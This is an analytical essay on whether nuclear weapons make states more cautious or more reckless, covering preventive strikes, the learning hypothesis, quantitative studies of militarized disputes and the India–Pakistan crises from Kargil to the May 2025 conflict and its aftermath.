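No state has attacked a known, usable nuclear arsenal to disarm its owner. Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers in June 2025, but Ukraine wanted to stop them from firing conventional missiles at its cities. The absence of disarming attacks is good evidence for Waltz's argument, especially since the Soviet Union left even China's small force alone in 1969.

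His account of the years before a state has a bomb has been much less accurate. He thought an early attack was unlikely because the victim could rebuild. He was right about rebuilding, since Iraq restarted its program after 1981, but Israel had attacked anyway. Governments will apparently go to war to delay a bomb by a few years. They may also have to repeat the attack, as Israel and the United States did in Iran after only eight months.

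Sagan predicted that preventive war would be a real danger, and the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran support him. They give much less support to his explanation, which was that military officers are biased towards such wars. Elected civilians ordered all five attacks in the table, so firm civilian control would not have prevented them. In 1981 the heads of Israel's military intelligence and of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, opposed the raid that Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted.

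All ten states that have built deliverable nuclear weapons did so without another state first bombing their nuclear facilities. Iraq, Syria and Iran had facilities bombed and have not built any. Bombing may therefore work better than its critics think, but attackers also choose their targets. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear-armed ally prepared to fight for them, and Israel and the United States, which led the attacks, were much stronger in the air. Bombing a better-protected country might have failed, which would be one reason nobody tried it.

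Iraq, Syria and Iran had no bomb, so they could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons after any of the five attacks. A future attacker might not know whether its target still had none. Iran may have enough material for ten weapons in places that nobody outside the country can inspect. By Waltz's reasoning, that doubt should make a third attack on Iran less likely, but much of it already existed when the second war began in February 2026.

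## Are nuclear states more dangerous in their first years?

Sobek, Foster and Robison, whose work the Rising Powers Initiative summarized, found that a state's risk of being attacked rose as it neared its first nuclear weapon and fell sharply once it had one. The risk did not fall below that of states that had never tried to build a bomb. This finding does not address how new nuclear states themselves behave.

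American intelligence analysts tried to answer this question for China in 1963, a year before the first Chinese nuclear test. Bell (2021) describes their confusion in *Nuclear Reactions*. The analysts wrote that a small arsenal was unlikely to change Chinese foreign policy much, but in the next paragraph they wrote that China would probably become more assertive. A senior official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent".

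According to the learning hypothesis, a new nuclear state takes more risks at first because its leaders expect too much from the weapons, then becomes more cautious as they discover the limits. Nuclear learning here means a change in a state's or leader's behaviour that comes from experience with nuclear weapons or crises. Waltz relied on this idea when he argued for a slow spread of nuclear weapons. If the risky period lasts ten years and one state arms every ten years, the world has about one inexperienced nuclear state at a time, but if five arm in the same decade, it has five, and some of them may be enemies.

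### Who learns?

Supporters of the hypothesis disagree about who learns. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who wrote an influential 1987 study of the subject, thought that people at all levels of a government gradually came to agree on sensible policies. Others put more weight on individual leaders' experiences. The difference matters because what a leader learns may be lost when that leader leaves office, while an organization can build lessons into its locks, procedures and training.

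The American armed forces provide some evidence of organizational learning. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, cite a count of nineteen accidents involving American nuclear weapons in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. By then, the United States had put code locks on many of its weapons. It had also stopped routine flights by nuclear-armed bombers after one crashed near Thule in 1968.

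But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came after these improvements. In 1983 Soviet satellites falsely reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty broke the rules by not passing on the warning. Three Soviet submarines caught fire or exploded in the 1980s, and at least two of them were carrying nuclear weapons. The superpowers' armed forces seem to have learned more about handling bombs than about interpreting warnings, though the Soviet forces may not have learned much about either.

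Knopf has stressed that rivals can also learn together. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate quickly. New nuclear states might avoid some early mistakes by studying what happened to the older ones.

Bell and Miller doubt that this happens easily. American officials concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented them from teaching Pakistan about code locks. Pakistan also had reason to distrust such help, since a foreign lock might make its weapons harder to use in a crisis. And a rival may take advantage of a government that does learn restraint.

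### Leaders who have feared a nuclear war

In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), Michael Cohen proposed that a leader who has just acquired nuclear weapons may make a few threats, find that nothing terrible happens and conclude that threats are safe. In his account, the leader becomes more cautious after coming to believe that a nuclear war may be about to start, because that fear is hard to forget.

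Cohen's main examples are Nikita Khrushchev and Pervez Musharraf. Khrushchev began threatening Western access to Berlin in 1958 and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. After the Cuban crisis he stopped pressing the West over Berlin, and in 1963 he agreed to a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Musharraf commanded Pakistan's army during the 1999 Kargil conflict. He reportedly expected an Indian attack during a later crisis, and afterwards entered peace talks with India.

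The timing of the Soviet case fits Cohen's account well, but it also fits Trachtenberg's view that political settlements calmed the superpowers. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, also avoided a new confrontation over Berlin. He had been a senior Soviet leader during the Cuban crisis and may have shared the fear, so his caution does little to show which explanation is right.

Richard Nixon's conduct is harder to explain if whole states learn caution. He was out of office during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. As president he considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam several times, and in October 1969 he put American nuclear forces on alert as a threat. By then the United States had been a nuclear state for twenty-four years. If caution depends on personal fear, each new leader may have to learn it, and an old nuclear state could become risky after an election or a coup.

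Leaders who learn this way must come close to the disaster they are learning to avoid. If five new nuclear states each went through one such crisis, with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war each time, the chance of at least one war would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Learning to win crises

Bell and Miller's main objection is that experience may teach governments to win crises instead of avoiding them. A leader who gains something by taking a risk in a crisis has a reason to take a bigger risk next time. North Korea could reasonably conclude that its weapons had won it diplomatic concessions, and American officials could conclude that an intense arms race helped them win the Cold War. Bell and Miller think that India and Pakistan have both become more willing to take risks since 1998.

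They also doubt that governments are good at learning about nuclear weapons. Secrecy keeps most people from studying the evidence, and many of those who can see it are military officers, who tend to favour offensive plans. The evidence is also ambiguous. Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs, the only nuclear weapons ever used in war, caused Japan to surrender in 1945. Nuclear weapons may even make learning less urgent, because a state that nobody dares to invade can survive its mistakes.

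Their standard for successful learning is demanding, however. They ask whether the superpowers came to see nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, accepted that each could destroy the other, and reduced the danger of accidents. They find some progress on accidents and very little on the rest, since both countries kept plans for using nuclear weapons first and neither fully gave up hope of superiority. But a government could keep such plans and still become more careful about confronting a nuclear rival. The superpowers had further scares, including an American alert during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, but none of their later confrontations was as dangerous as the one over Cuba.

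### Do disputes change with experience?

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, tested the learning hypothesis with data on militarized disputes. He looked at whether the target of a challenge reciprocated, meaning that it answered with its own threat, display or use of force. Suppose one country sends warships towards an island that another claims. The second country reciprocates if it sends ships too, but not if it only sends a protest.

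Horowitz measured a state's nuclear experience by how long it had owned nuclear weapons. He found that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate other states' challenges, and that other states were significantly more likely to reciprocate theirs. Both effects reversed as states gained experience. He thought states learned by trial and error where their weapons would make a difference.

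An experienced nuclear state that answers fewer challenges with force looks more cautious. But when other countries stop answering its challenges with force, they may be giving in, perhaps because the state has learned which threats work. That would be closer to Bell and Miller's view than to Waltz's. Horowitz's results are therefore good evidence that the bomb's effect changes over time, but only partial evidence that nuclear states become more peaceful.

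The number of years a state has had nuclear weapons is also a rough measure of experience, because it gives a quiet year the same weight as 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have had nuclear weapons the longest, but over that time their arsenals also grew, Britain and France gave up their empires, and the Cold War ended. Any change in these states' behaviour over those decades did not necessarily come from learning.

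The political science site Good Authority published a simpler comparison of how often states got into militarized disputes before and after acquiring the bomb, using data up to 2001. The yearly rate fell in China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, and rose in the Soviet Union and South Africa. The pattern was the same for disputes the states started themselves. After adjustments for economic size and worldwide trends, having nuclear weapons was associated with about 0.5 fewer disputes per year, a result close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

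This is mildly encouraging, but the Soviet Union had only four pre-nuclear years to count and the United States had none. Averages over a state's whole nuclear period could also hide a few dangerous years at the beginning. Pakistan's average fell even though the Kargil conflict began less than a year after Pakistan's first tests.

### Do nuclear weapons prevent war or encourage it?

Most statistical studies have asked whether nuclear weapons affect conflict at all, without considering how long states have had them. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one of two states had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war became far less likely, but the two states took more risks in smaller disputes. This fits the stability–instability paradox.

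Rauchhaus's model implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the question and found no significant reduction in war between nuclear states, and no increase in small disputes between them. They did find more low-level conflict, but not more war, between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They thought this was because nuclear states take on wider interests, not because they rely on nuclear weapons for protection while attacking stronger countries.

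In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023), Suh questioned the idea that nuclear weapons embolden their owners, arguing that Bell and Miller's method depended on doubtful assumptions about how alike different pairs of states are. The United States, for instance, has military interests all over the world and would probably get into many disputes even without nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), a summary for the University of California's conflict institute, Suh reported that nuclear states were no more likely than others to start disputes and less likely to be involved in them. One explanation is that a nuclear threat is easier to believe from a state defending its own territory than from one seizing someone else's.

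Countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build a bomb, so they would probably have more disputes than other countries even if the bomb changed nothing. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to isolate the weapons' effect by modelling why states acquire them. Once they allowed for this, nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought. Other researchers have since reproduced the finding about status, with an identical coefficient of 0.168 and a standard error of 0.033, but their check did not cover the finding about fighting, which is more important here.

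### A 950 per cent increase in disputes

In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) reported the most striking evidence for the stability–instability paradox. They called a pair of nuclear states stable if each could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A change from instability to stability was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute.

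They explained this with a model in which two states first decide whether to start a conventional war and then whether to launch nuclear weapons. If one state could destroy most of the other's arsenal, the weaker one would expect an attack and might launch first. Both foresee this, so neither starts even a small war. If neither can gain from striking first, a conventional war looks safer and either may be tempted to start one. Kroenig and Trager accepted that other plausible models give different answers. If nuclear war can begin by accident, for example, a weak state may start a small conflict because it expects its stronger enemy to fear escalation.

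Their data cover 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992, where a pair-year is one pair of nuclear states observed for one year. There were 46 disputes. The rates they give work out as follows:

| | Pair-years | Disputes | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable pairs | 318 | 14 | 4% |
| Stable pairs | 306 | 32 | 10% |

In these raw figures, disputes were about 2.4 times as common in stable pairs, an increase of roughly 140 per cent. The larger figure comes from a statistical model of an imaginary pair with average distance, trade and military strength. That pair's estimated yearly chance of a dispute is 0.05 per cent if it is unstable and 0.5 per cent if it is stable. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from almost zero to 0.4 per cent for the unstable pair and to 3.4 per cent for the stable one. The relationship was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

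Kroenig and Trager also checked whether powerful, quarrelsome states were simply more likely to build forces that could reach each other. Allowing for this reduced the increase to about 400 per cent. The relationship remained significant when they left out the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

If they are right, the learning hypothesis has the timing partly wrong. A new nuclear state often needs years to build missiles that can reach its main enemy, and it would have fewer disputes with nuclear rivals in those years than after its arsenal matured. Horowitz's results do not directly contradict this, because he studied how states responded to challenges from all kinds of opponents. But the two findings suggest very different times to worry.

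Counting direct disputes may also miss much of the conflict. In the 1980s, for example, the United States armed Afghan fighters against the Soviet army without fighting it directly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of such indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. They think researchers have reached such different results partly because earlier data left it out.

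### Too few nuclear states, too few wars

The small number of cases is another reason. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, counted 44 pairs of states that were both nuclear-armed at some time between 1954 and 2010. Of these, 25 had no militarized conflict, and many were allies or were far apart. The table shows the average level of conflict per year on a scale that combines hostility and deaths, where zero means no dispute.

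| Pair or group | Pair-years | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 |
| Britain–France | 51 | 0.00 |
| All pairs with two nuclear states | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| All pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| All pairs with none | 513,622 | 0.01 |

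Multiplying each pair's average conflict by its number of years shows that the five most hostile pairs account for roughly 85 per cent of all conflict between nuclear states. India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter, though they make up 2 per cent of the pair-years. A researcher who treats a few countries differently in the data can therefore change the result for nuclear weapons in general. The years are also not independent, since India and Pakistan were still in the same quarrel in 2000 as in 1999.

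Wars are rarer still. Suppose that similar pairs of states without nuclear weapons had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in any year. Even if the bomb made no difference, the chance of seeing no war in 1,115 pair-years would be

0.999¹¹¹⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.

An absence of war would then be weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent it. A statistical model can still produce an enormous effect, because a zero probability of war best fits a group with no wars. The result also depends heavily on whether the Kargil conflict is classed as a war. By some counts it killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold. Including it would make the rate for nuclear pairs about one war per 1,100 pair-years, close to the rate assumed for the other pairs.

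Another problem is that Rauchhaus compared nuclear pairs with every other pair of states in the world, including pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica that were never likely to fight. Those pairs make non-nuclear relationships look very peaceful, and they are little help in judging how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve this with synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison from several real cases. For India and Pakistan, they looked for a weighted mixture of other pairs of rival states whose conflict had followed a similar path before 1990, the year they treat Pakistan as becoming a nuclear state. They used the mixture to estimate how much conflict there would have been afterwards without a Pakistani bomb. They did the same for China and India from 1988 and for North Korea and the United States from 2006.

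Only India and Pakistan had substantially more conflict than the artificial pair. Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that the paradox may occur only when a weaker state cares more about the dispute than its stronger opponent does. Pakistan cares intensely about Kashmir, while neither China nor India cared as much about their border after the 1960s. North Korea should also fit this description, but its conflict with the United States did not clearly increase.

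The method requires a good match and enough years of data afterwards. The data end in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first test. They also exclude the 2020 border clash between China and India, in which at least twenty Indian soldiers died. With so few rival pairs, even a better method cannot show whether India and Pakistan are an exception or typical of new nuclear rivalries.

### Why Britain and South Africa behaved differently

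Studies that estimate one average effect may also be asking too simple a question. Bell argues that governments use nuclear weapons to pursue goals they already have, so the effects depend on the state's circumstances. He distinguishes six possible changes in foreign policy:

| Change | What the state does after getting the bomb |
|---|---|
| Aggression | Pushes harder in disputes it already has |
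| Expansion | Takes on new interests or commitments |
| Independence | Relies less on its allies |
| Bolstering | Does more to support its allies |
| Steadfastness | Resists pressure more firmly |
| Compromise | Becomes more willing to settle disputes |

His predictions depend on whether the state is at war or faces a serious threat to its territory, whether it has a more powerful ally, and whether its own power is rising or declining. The United States, a rising power in 1945, used the bomb to support new alliances around the world while sending most of its soldiers home.

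Britain in the 1950s was a declining power with a strong ally. Its leaders used nuclear weapons to reassure friends who doubted that Britain could still protect them, to resist challenges to its position abroad, and to depend less on the United States. Bell does not think the bomb made Britain more aggressive. But aggression can be hard to separate from these other aims. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956, it attacked another country to defend an old position, and it acted independently of Washington in doing so.

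South Africa was fighting in Angola when it acquired its first bomb in 1979, and it had a hostile, Soviet-backed government close to territory it controlled. Bell compares its operations in Angola before and after that year and classes the change as aggression. The evidence is less clear than in Pakistan's case. South Africa had already invaded Angola in 1975, before it had nuclear weapons, and it kept its bombs secret, so its enemies could only suspect that they existed. Its own leaders may still have felt safer, which could have led them to take more risks.

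These states did not all start out reckless and then grow cautious. Britain seems to have had no especially reckless phase, while South Africa stayed in Angola until a settlement in 1988 gave it a way to leave. A country that acquires nuclear weapons during a territorial conflict may remain dangerous until the conflict ends, however much experience its leaders gain.

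## What have the India–Pakistan crises shown?

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, which they have divided between them since their first war in 1947–48. They fought again in 1965 and 1971, before either had nuclear weapons. Since their nuclear tests of May 1998, they have had six serious crises, more than any other pair of nuclear states. Pakistani soldiers set off the first, and the other five began with attacks by gunmen or bombers whom India linked to Pakistan.

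### What each side says it would do

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major chemical or biological attack. Its doctrine, which the government summarized in January 2003, promises "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory, or on its forces anywhere. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the no-first-use pledge would depend on circumstances. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, calls the pledge hollow in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), because India could use its missiles stored in canisters or carried on submarines in a surprise attack. Those missiles would also help India to retaliate, so its intentions can't be inferred from them alone.

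Pakistan has never made such a pledge. It cannot match the conventional forces of India, which spent $92.1 billion on its military in 2025, according to SIPRI figures in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). In early 2002, Khalid Kidwai, who then oversaw Pakistan's arsenal, told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. These thresholds are vague, so Indian planners can't be sure how far they can safely go. Pakistani officials now call their policy "full-spectrum deterrence", meaning that nuclear weapons should discourage attacks of every size, including a small invasion.

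The two doctrines would collide if Pakistan fired a short-range Nasr missile at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. India has promised massive retaliation for that, but Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities with its remaining warheads. Pakistan's leaders might therefore doubt that India would carry out its threat. Suppose they value stopping the invasion at 100 and would lose 1,000 if India retaliated massively. Firing looks worthwhile if they put the chance of that retaliation below

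100 / 1,000 = 10 per cent.

The closer they come to losing the country, the more they have to gain by stopping the invasion, and the more risk they might accept.

### From Kargil to Mumbai

| Crisis | Trigger | Furthest use of force | Deaths | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, May–July 1999 | Pakistani troops seized posts on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir | Ground fighting and Indian air strikes, all on India's side | About 1,000, perhaps more | India retook many posts, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure |
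| December 2001 to October 2002 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Mobilization of up to a million troops, with shelling in Kashmir | Nine at the parliament, over 30 in a later attack, and hundreds of Indian soldiers, many in accidents | Pakistan promised to stop militants crossing into India |
| Mumbai, November 2008 | Ten gunmen attacked hotels, a railway station and other sites | None by either state | 166 victims | India chose diplomatic pressure |
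| Uri, September 2016 | Gunmen attacked an Indian army base | Indian raid a short way into Pakistani-held Kashmir | 19 Indian soldiers and, by Pakistan's count, two of its own | Pakistan denied that the raid had happened |
| Balakot, February 2019 | A suicide bomber hit an Indian convoy at Pulwama | Air strikes by both sides | 40 at Pulwama and at least seven afterwards | Pakistan returned a captured pilot |
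| May 2025 | Gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam | Missile and drone attacks far beyond Kashmir | 26 at Pahalgam, then fewer than 200 | The two armies agreed a ceasefire after American diplomacy |

The Pakistani soldiers who occupied the mountain posts near Kargil initially posed as Kashmiri militants. India attacked them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, the military boundary in Kashmir. That order slowed the fighting and led to more Indian deaths. At the end of May 1999, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles, but Pakistani officials deny that it did so. Clinton met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif,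 on 4 July and pressed him to withdraw. India was already winning on the ground by then, so it is hard to tell how much difference Clinton made.

After the attack on its parliament in December 2001, India began moving about half a million soldiers to the border, and Pakistan did the same. The Indian army took about three weeks to get into position. By then Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was about to ban the two militant groups that India blamed, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad. The danger rose again in May 2002, when gunmen killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp, many of them soldiers' relatives. Pakistan tested three missiles within four days that month. Musharraf later said he had warned India not to expect a conventional war if its troops crossed the border. After the tests, the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained Musharraf's promise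 to end infiltration permanently.

Indian officers concluded that they had mobilized too slowly. In 2004 the army described a plan, known as Cold Start, to send smaller forces into Pakistan within days, before other governments could intervene. Pakistan developed the Nasr, a nuclear weapon designed to stop such an invasion, largely in response. Each side was trying to fix the weakness it had seen in 2002.

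India did not use force after the Mumbai attack of 2008, although Lashkar-e-Taiba killed far more people there than had died in the parliament attack. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, at first favoured retaliation but later defended the decision to hold back, arguing that an attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army and done Lashkar-e-Taiba little lasting harm. The crisis still became dangerous when a hoax caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert.

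India gave Pakistan evidence about the Mumbai attackers and says that Pakistan never properly punished those responsible. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on thirty interviews with experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries. Some of the Indians said this experience had made them deeply sceptical of joint investigations. It also made restraint harder to defend after the next attack.

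### India starts to strike back

Eleven days after the attack at Uri in 2016, Indian special forces crossed the Line of Control and attacked what India called staging posts for militants. India had made small raids across the line before, but this time it announced the operation. Pakistan said there had been only an exchange of fire. This denial gave Pakistan a way to avoid retaliating, though its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had talked that month of using nuclear weapons if India threatened the country's safety.

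Narendra Modi's government went further in 2019, when its aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot that it described as a Jaish-e-Muhammad training camp. Satellite pictures showed little damage. The next day, Pakistan bombed open ground near Indian military positions, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Indian air defences shot down one of their own helicopters by mistake, killing six airmen and a civilian. Pakistan called a meeting of its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles if Pakistan harmed the pilot. The United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates urged restraint, and Pakistan sent the pilot home within three days.

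Both governments told their citizens that they had won. Neither side's bombs had killed many people, and the pilot had survived being shot down and attacked by villagers. Leaders on both sides might have found it much harder to stop if the bombs had killed more people or the pilot had died.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Witnesses said the gunmen singled out Hindu men. An offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba called the Resistance Front claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement on sharing rivers that had lasted through all the earlier crises. Pakistan called the attack a "false flag" operation and proposed a joint investigation, which India refused. Pakistan also warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Its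 farms depend heavily on these rivers, and economic strangulation was one of Kidwai's four thresholds for nuclear use.

Modi met his military chiefs on 29 April. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, recalled that Modi told them to choose their own time but added that "we should have evidence", according to The New Indian Express's *'Big lesson for Pakistan'* (2026). India had lacked convincing evidence of damage after Balakot.

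Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites, five in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. According to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the Indian army seems to have hit seven sites near Kashmir with guided artillery and drones. Air strikes hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, two cities in Punjab with long-standing links to militant groups. India had not struck so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war, and it had never before used cruise missiles against Pakistan.

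India avoided Pakistani military targets that night and described its attack as "non-escalatory". This restraint may have contributed to Indian aircraft losses, because the aircraft were more exposed without a prior attack on Pakistan's air defences. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six, and Clary found evidence for up to four losses. He thought the crisis could have ended that day, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently didn't think those losses were enough to deter another attack.

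For the next two nights the fighting was mostly between drones and air defences. India reported attacks on fifteen places and sent drones of its own against Pakistani radars, including one at Lahore. Pakistan denied attacking, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian strikes as new aggression. Even those who believed India's account could see hitting Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, as a disproportionate response to drones over smaller Indian towns. Meanwhile, shelling and gunfire killed more than 50 people near the Line of Control, possibly most of the deaths in the conflict.

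### The last night

The fighting grew much worse on the night of 9–10 May, and it remains unclear who escalated first. India seems to have intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile soon after midnight. It says that missiles began flying towards its air bases at 1:40 a.m., Indian time. In McClafferty's chronology, India launched its own missile strikes at the same time. About half an hour later, Pakistan's military spokesman accused India of firing six missiles that had all landed in India, but there is no evidence for this claim. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian one.

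India hit at least eleven sites that night: seven air bases, three radar stations and one site with a command or drone role. Pakistan fired ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at India for the first time. Satellite pictures confirm damage at most of the Pakistani air bases but show no clear damage to Indian ones, so Indian defences probably stopped most of the missiles or the missiles missed. Neither country's piloted aircraft are known to have entered the other's airspace during the four days.

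The most dangerous target was Nur Khan, an air base beside Rawalpindi, the city where Pakistan's military has its headquarters. The Strategic Plans Division, which runs the nuclear arsenal, has offices a little over a kilometre from the base. Pakistani leaders could have read the strike as a rehearsal for killing the people who would order retaliation. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that striking near a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had no intention of attacking nuclear facilities. SIPRI judged that some of the bases India hit probably had nuclear roles. There is hardly any evidence for a rumour that India also bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills.

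Around 8 a.m. Indian time, news agencies reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. Clary considers this the most open nuclear signal of the conflict, and found fewer such signals than in many earlier crises.

### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day he telephoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. CNN reported that "alarming intelligence" had changed his mind, but accounts of that intelligence differ. The *New York Times* connected American fears to the strike on Nur Khan, which came hours after the call. The *Wall Street Journal* reported intelligence that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile. Clary thinks that American agencies may have seen Pakistan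 preparing its ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the governments involved can say which account is right, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the crisis became.

The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, on the morning of 10 May and offered to help start talks. Rubio also called India's foreign minister, who reportedly answered that any proposal had to come through the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs. The Pakistani operations chief had tried that hotline at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his counterpart did not answer. The two chiefs spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed to a ceasefire at 3:30. President Trump announced it before either government did.

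Several basic facts are still in dispute:

| Question | India's position | Pakistan's position | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind Pahalgam? | Militants whom Pakistan supports | India staged it or exploited it | Most governments accepted India's view, given Pakistan's record, but India published little proof |
| Who died in the first strikes? | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan expected an attack and had worked to empty likely targets, so a high militant toll is doubtful |
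| How many aircraft did India lose on 7 May? | Some, but not six | Six | Good evidence of three crash sites, with a possible fourth |
| Did Pakistan send drones on 7–9 May? | Yes, several hundred | No, not until the last night | Videos show Indian air defences firing on both nights |
| Why did the fighting stop? | Pakistan asked for a ceasefire | The United States mediated | Both the American calls and the hotline played a part |

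Indian officials have since added detail but settled little. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, presented the conflict in a lecture as a three-phase Indian victory. The journalist Sushant Singh called this account "porous" in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) and argued that it exposed the risk of nuclear escalation. Operation Sindoor is India's name for its attacks.

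### Since the ceasefire

Two days after the fighting ended, Modi said that India would strike back after any terrorist attack, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would treat governments that sponsor terrorists like the terrorists. Deshpande's *The political resolve was to do something big* (2026), an interview with Chauhan, describes India's new policy as treating terrorist attacks as acts of war. Its first test came in November 2025, when a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. India called the bombing terrorism but did not attack Pakistan, so the policy leaves India's leaders more choice than they imply in their speeches. They may still find it hard to hold back after an attack that they publicly blame on Pakistan.

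Both armies are preparing for another conflict. In a letter of July 2026, India's army chief, General Dhiraj Seth, told officers to be ready for "Operation Sindoor 2.0", according to *Op Sindoor 2.0 and Op Snow Leopard 2.0* (2026). Akram writes that Pakistan's new conventional missile force can reach military sites anywhere in India. That force has its own command, but Pakistan has also put all its conventional and nuclear forces under a single chief of defence forces. This may speed up decisions, but it also leaves fewer people who can object.

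Pakistan's spending on conventional missiles casts doubt on its nuclear doctrine. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarized in IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026), argued that full-spectrum deterrence had failed to deliver what Pakistan's leaders promised. Nuclear weapons were supposed to discourage attacks of every size, yet India bombed Pakistani air bases. Pakistan's government replies that India went no further. Chauhan warned in Rana's *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'* (2026) that Pakistan's new defence pacts might make it overconfident.

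The channels for managing a crisis have changed little. The military hotline works only when political leaders want to use it. A 1988 agreement forbids attacks on each other's nuclear installations, and some of McClafferty's interviewees credited it with keeping such sites off the target lists in 2025. The agreement does not cover air bases that may house nuclear-capable aircraft. By late November 2026, India was still refusing talks on the wider disputes, and the Indus Waters Treaty was still suspended.

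The ceasefire has mostly held. In July 2026 troops exchanged fire across the Line of Control for nearly 90 minutes, without reported casualties, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Army Opens Fire After Suspicious Movement Along Rajouri LoC*. Vesti's *На участке линии разграничения Индии и Пакистана произошла перестрелка* (2026) reported that the Indian channel NDTV called this the first major violation since May 2025. Indian soldiers fired again on 16 November after seeing suspicious movement, according to IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026). Five days later, Akram still treated May 2025 as the most recent conflict between the two countries.

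### Do the weapons limit these crises or cause them?

Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty made the optimists' case in *Fearful Symmetry* (2005). They concluded that fear of nuclear war did more than American diplomacy or the balance of conventional forces to stop the India–Pakistan crises between the 1980s and 2002 from becoming major wars.

Comparing Kargil with 1965 illustrates their argument best. In 1965 Pakistan sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, India eventually responded by invading Pakistan towards Lahore, and thousands of soldiers died. In 1999 Pakistan again sent troops across the Line of Control, but India kept its forces on its own side. The later crises also fit the argument. India has not sent its army across the international border since 1971, and even in 2025 neither army tried to seize territory. All six crises together killed far fewer soldiers than the 1971 war.

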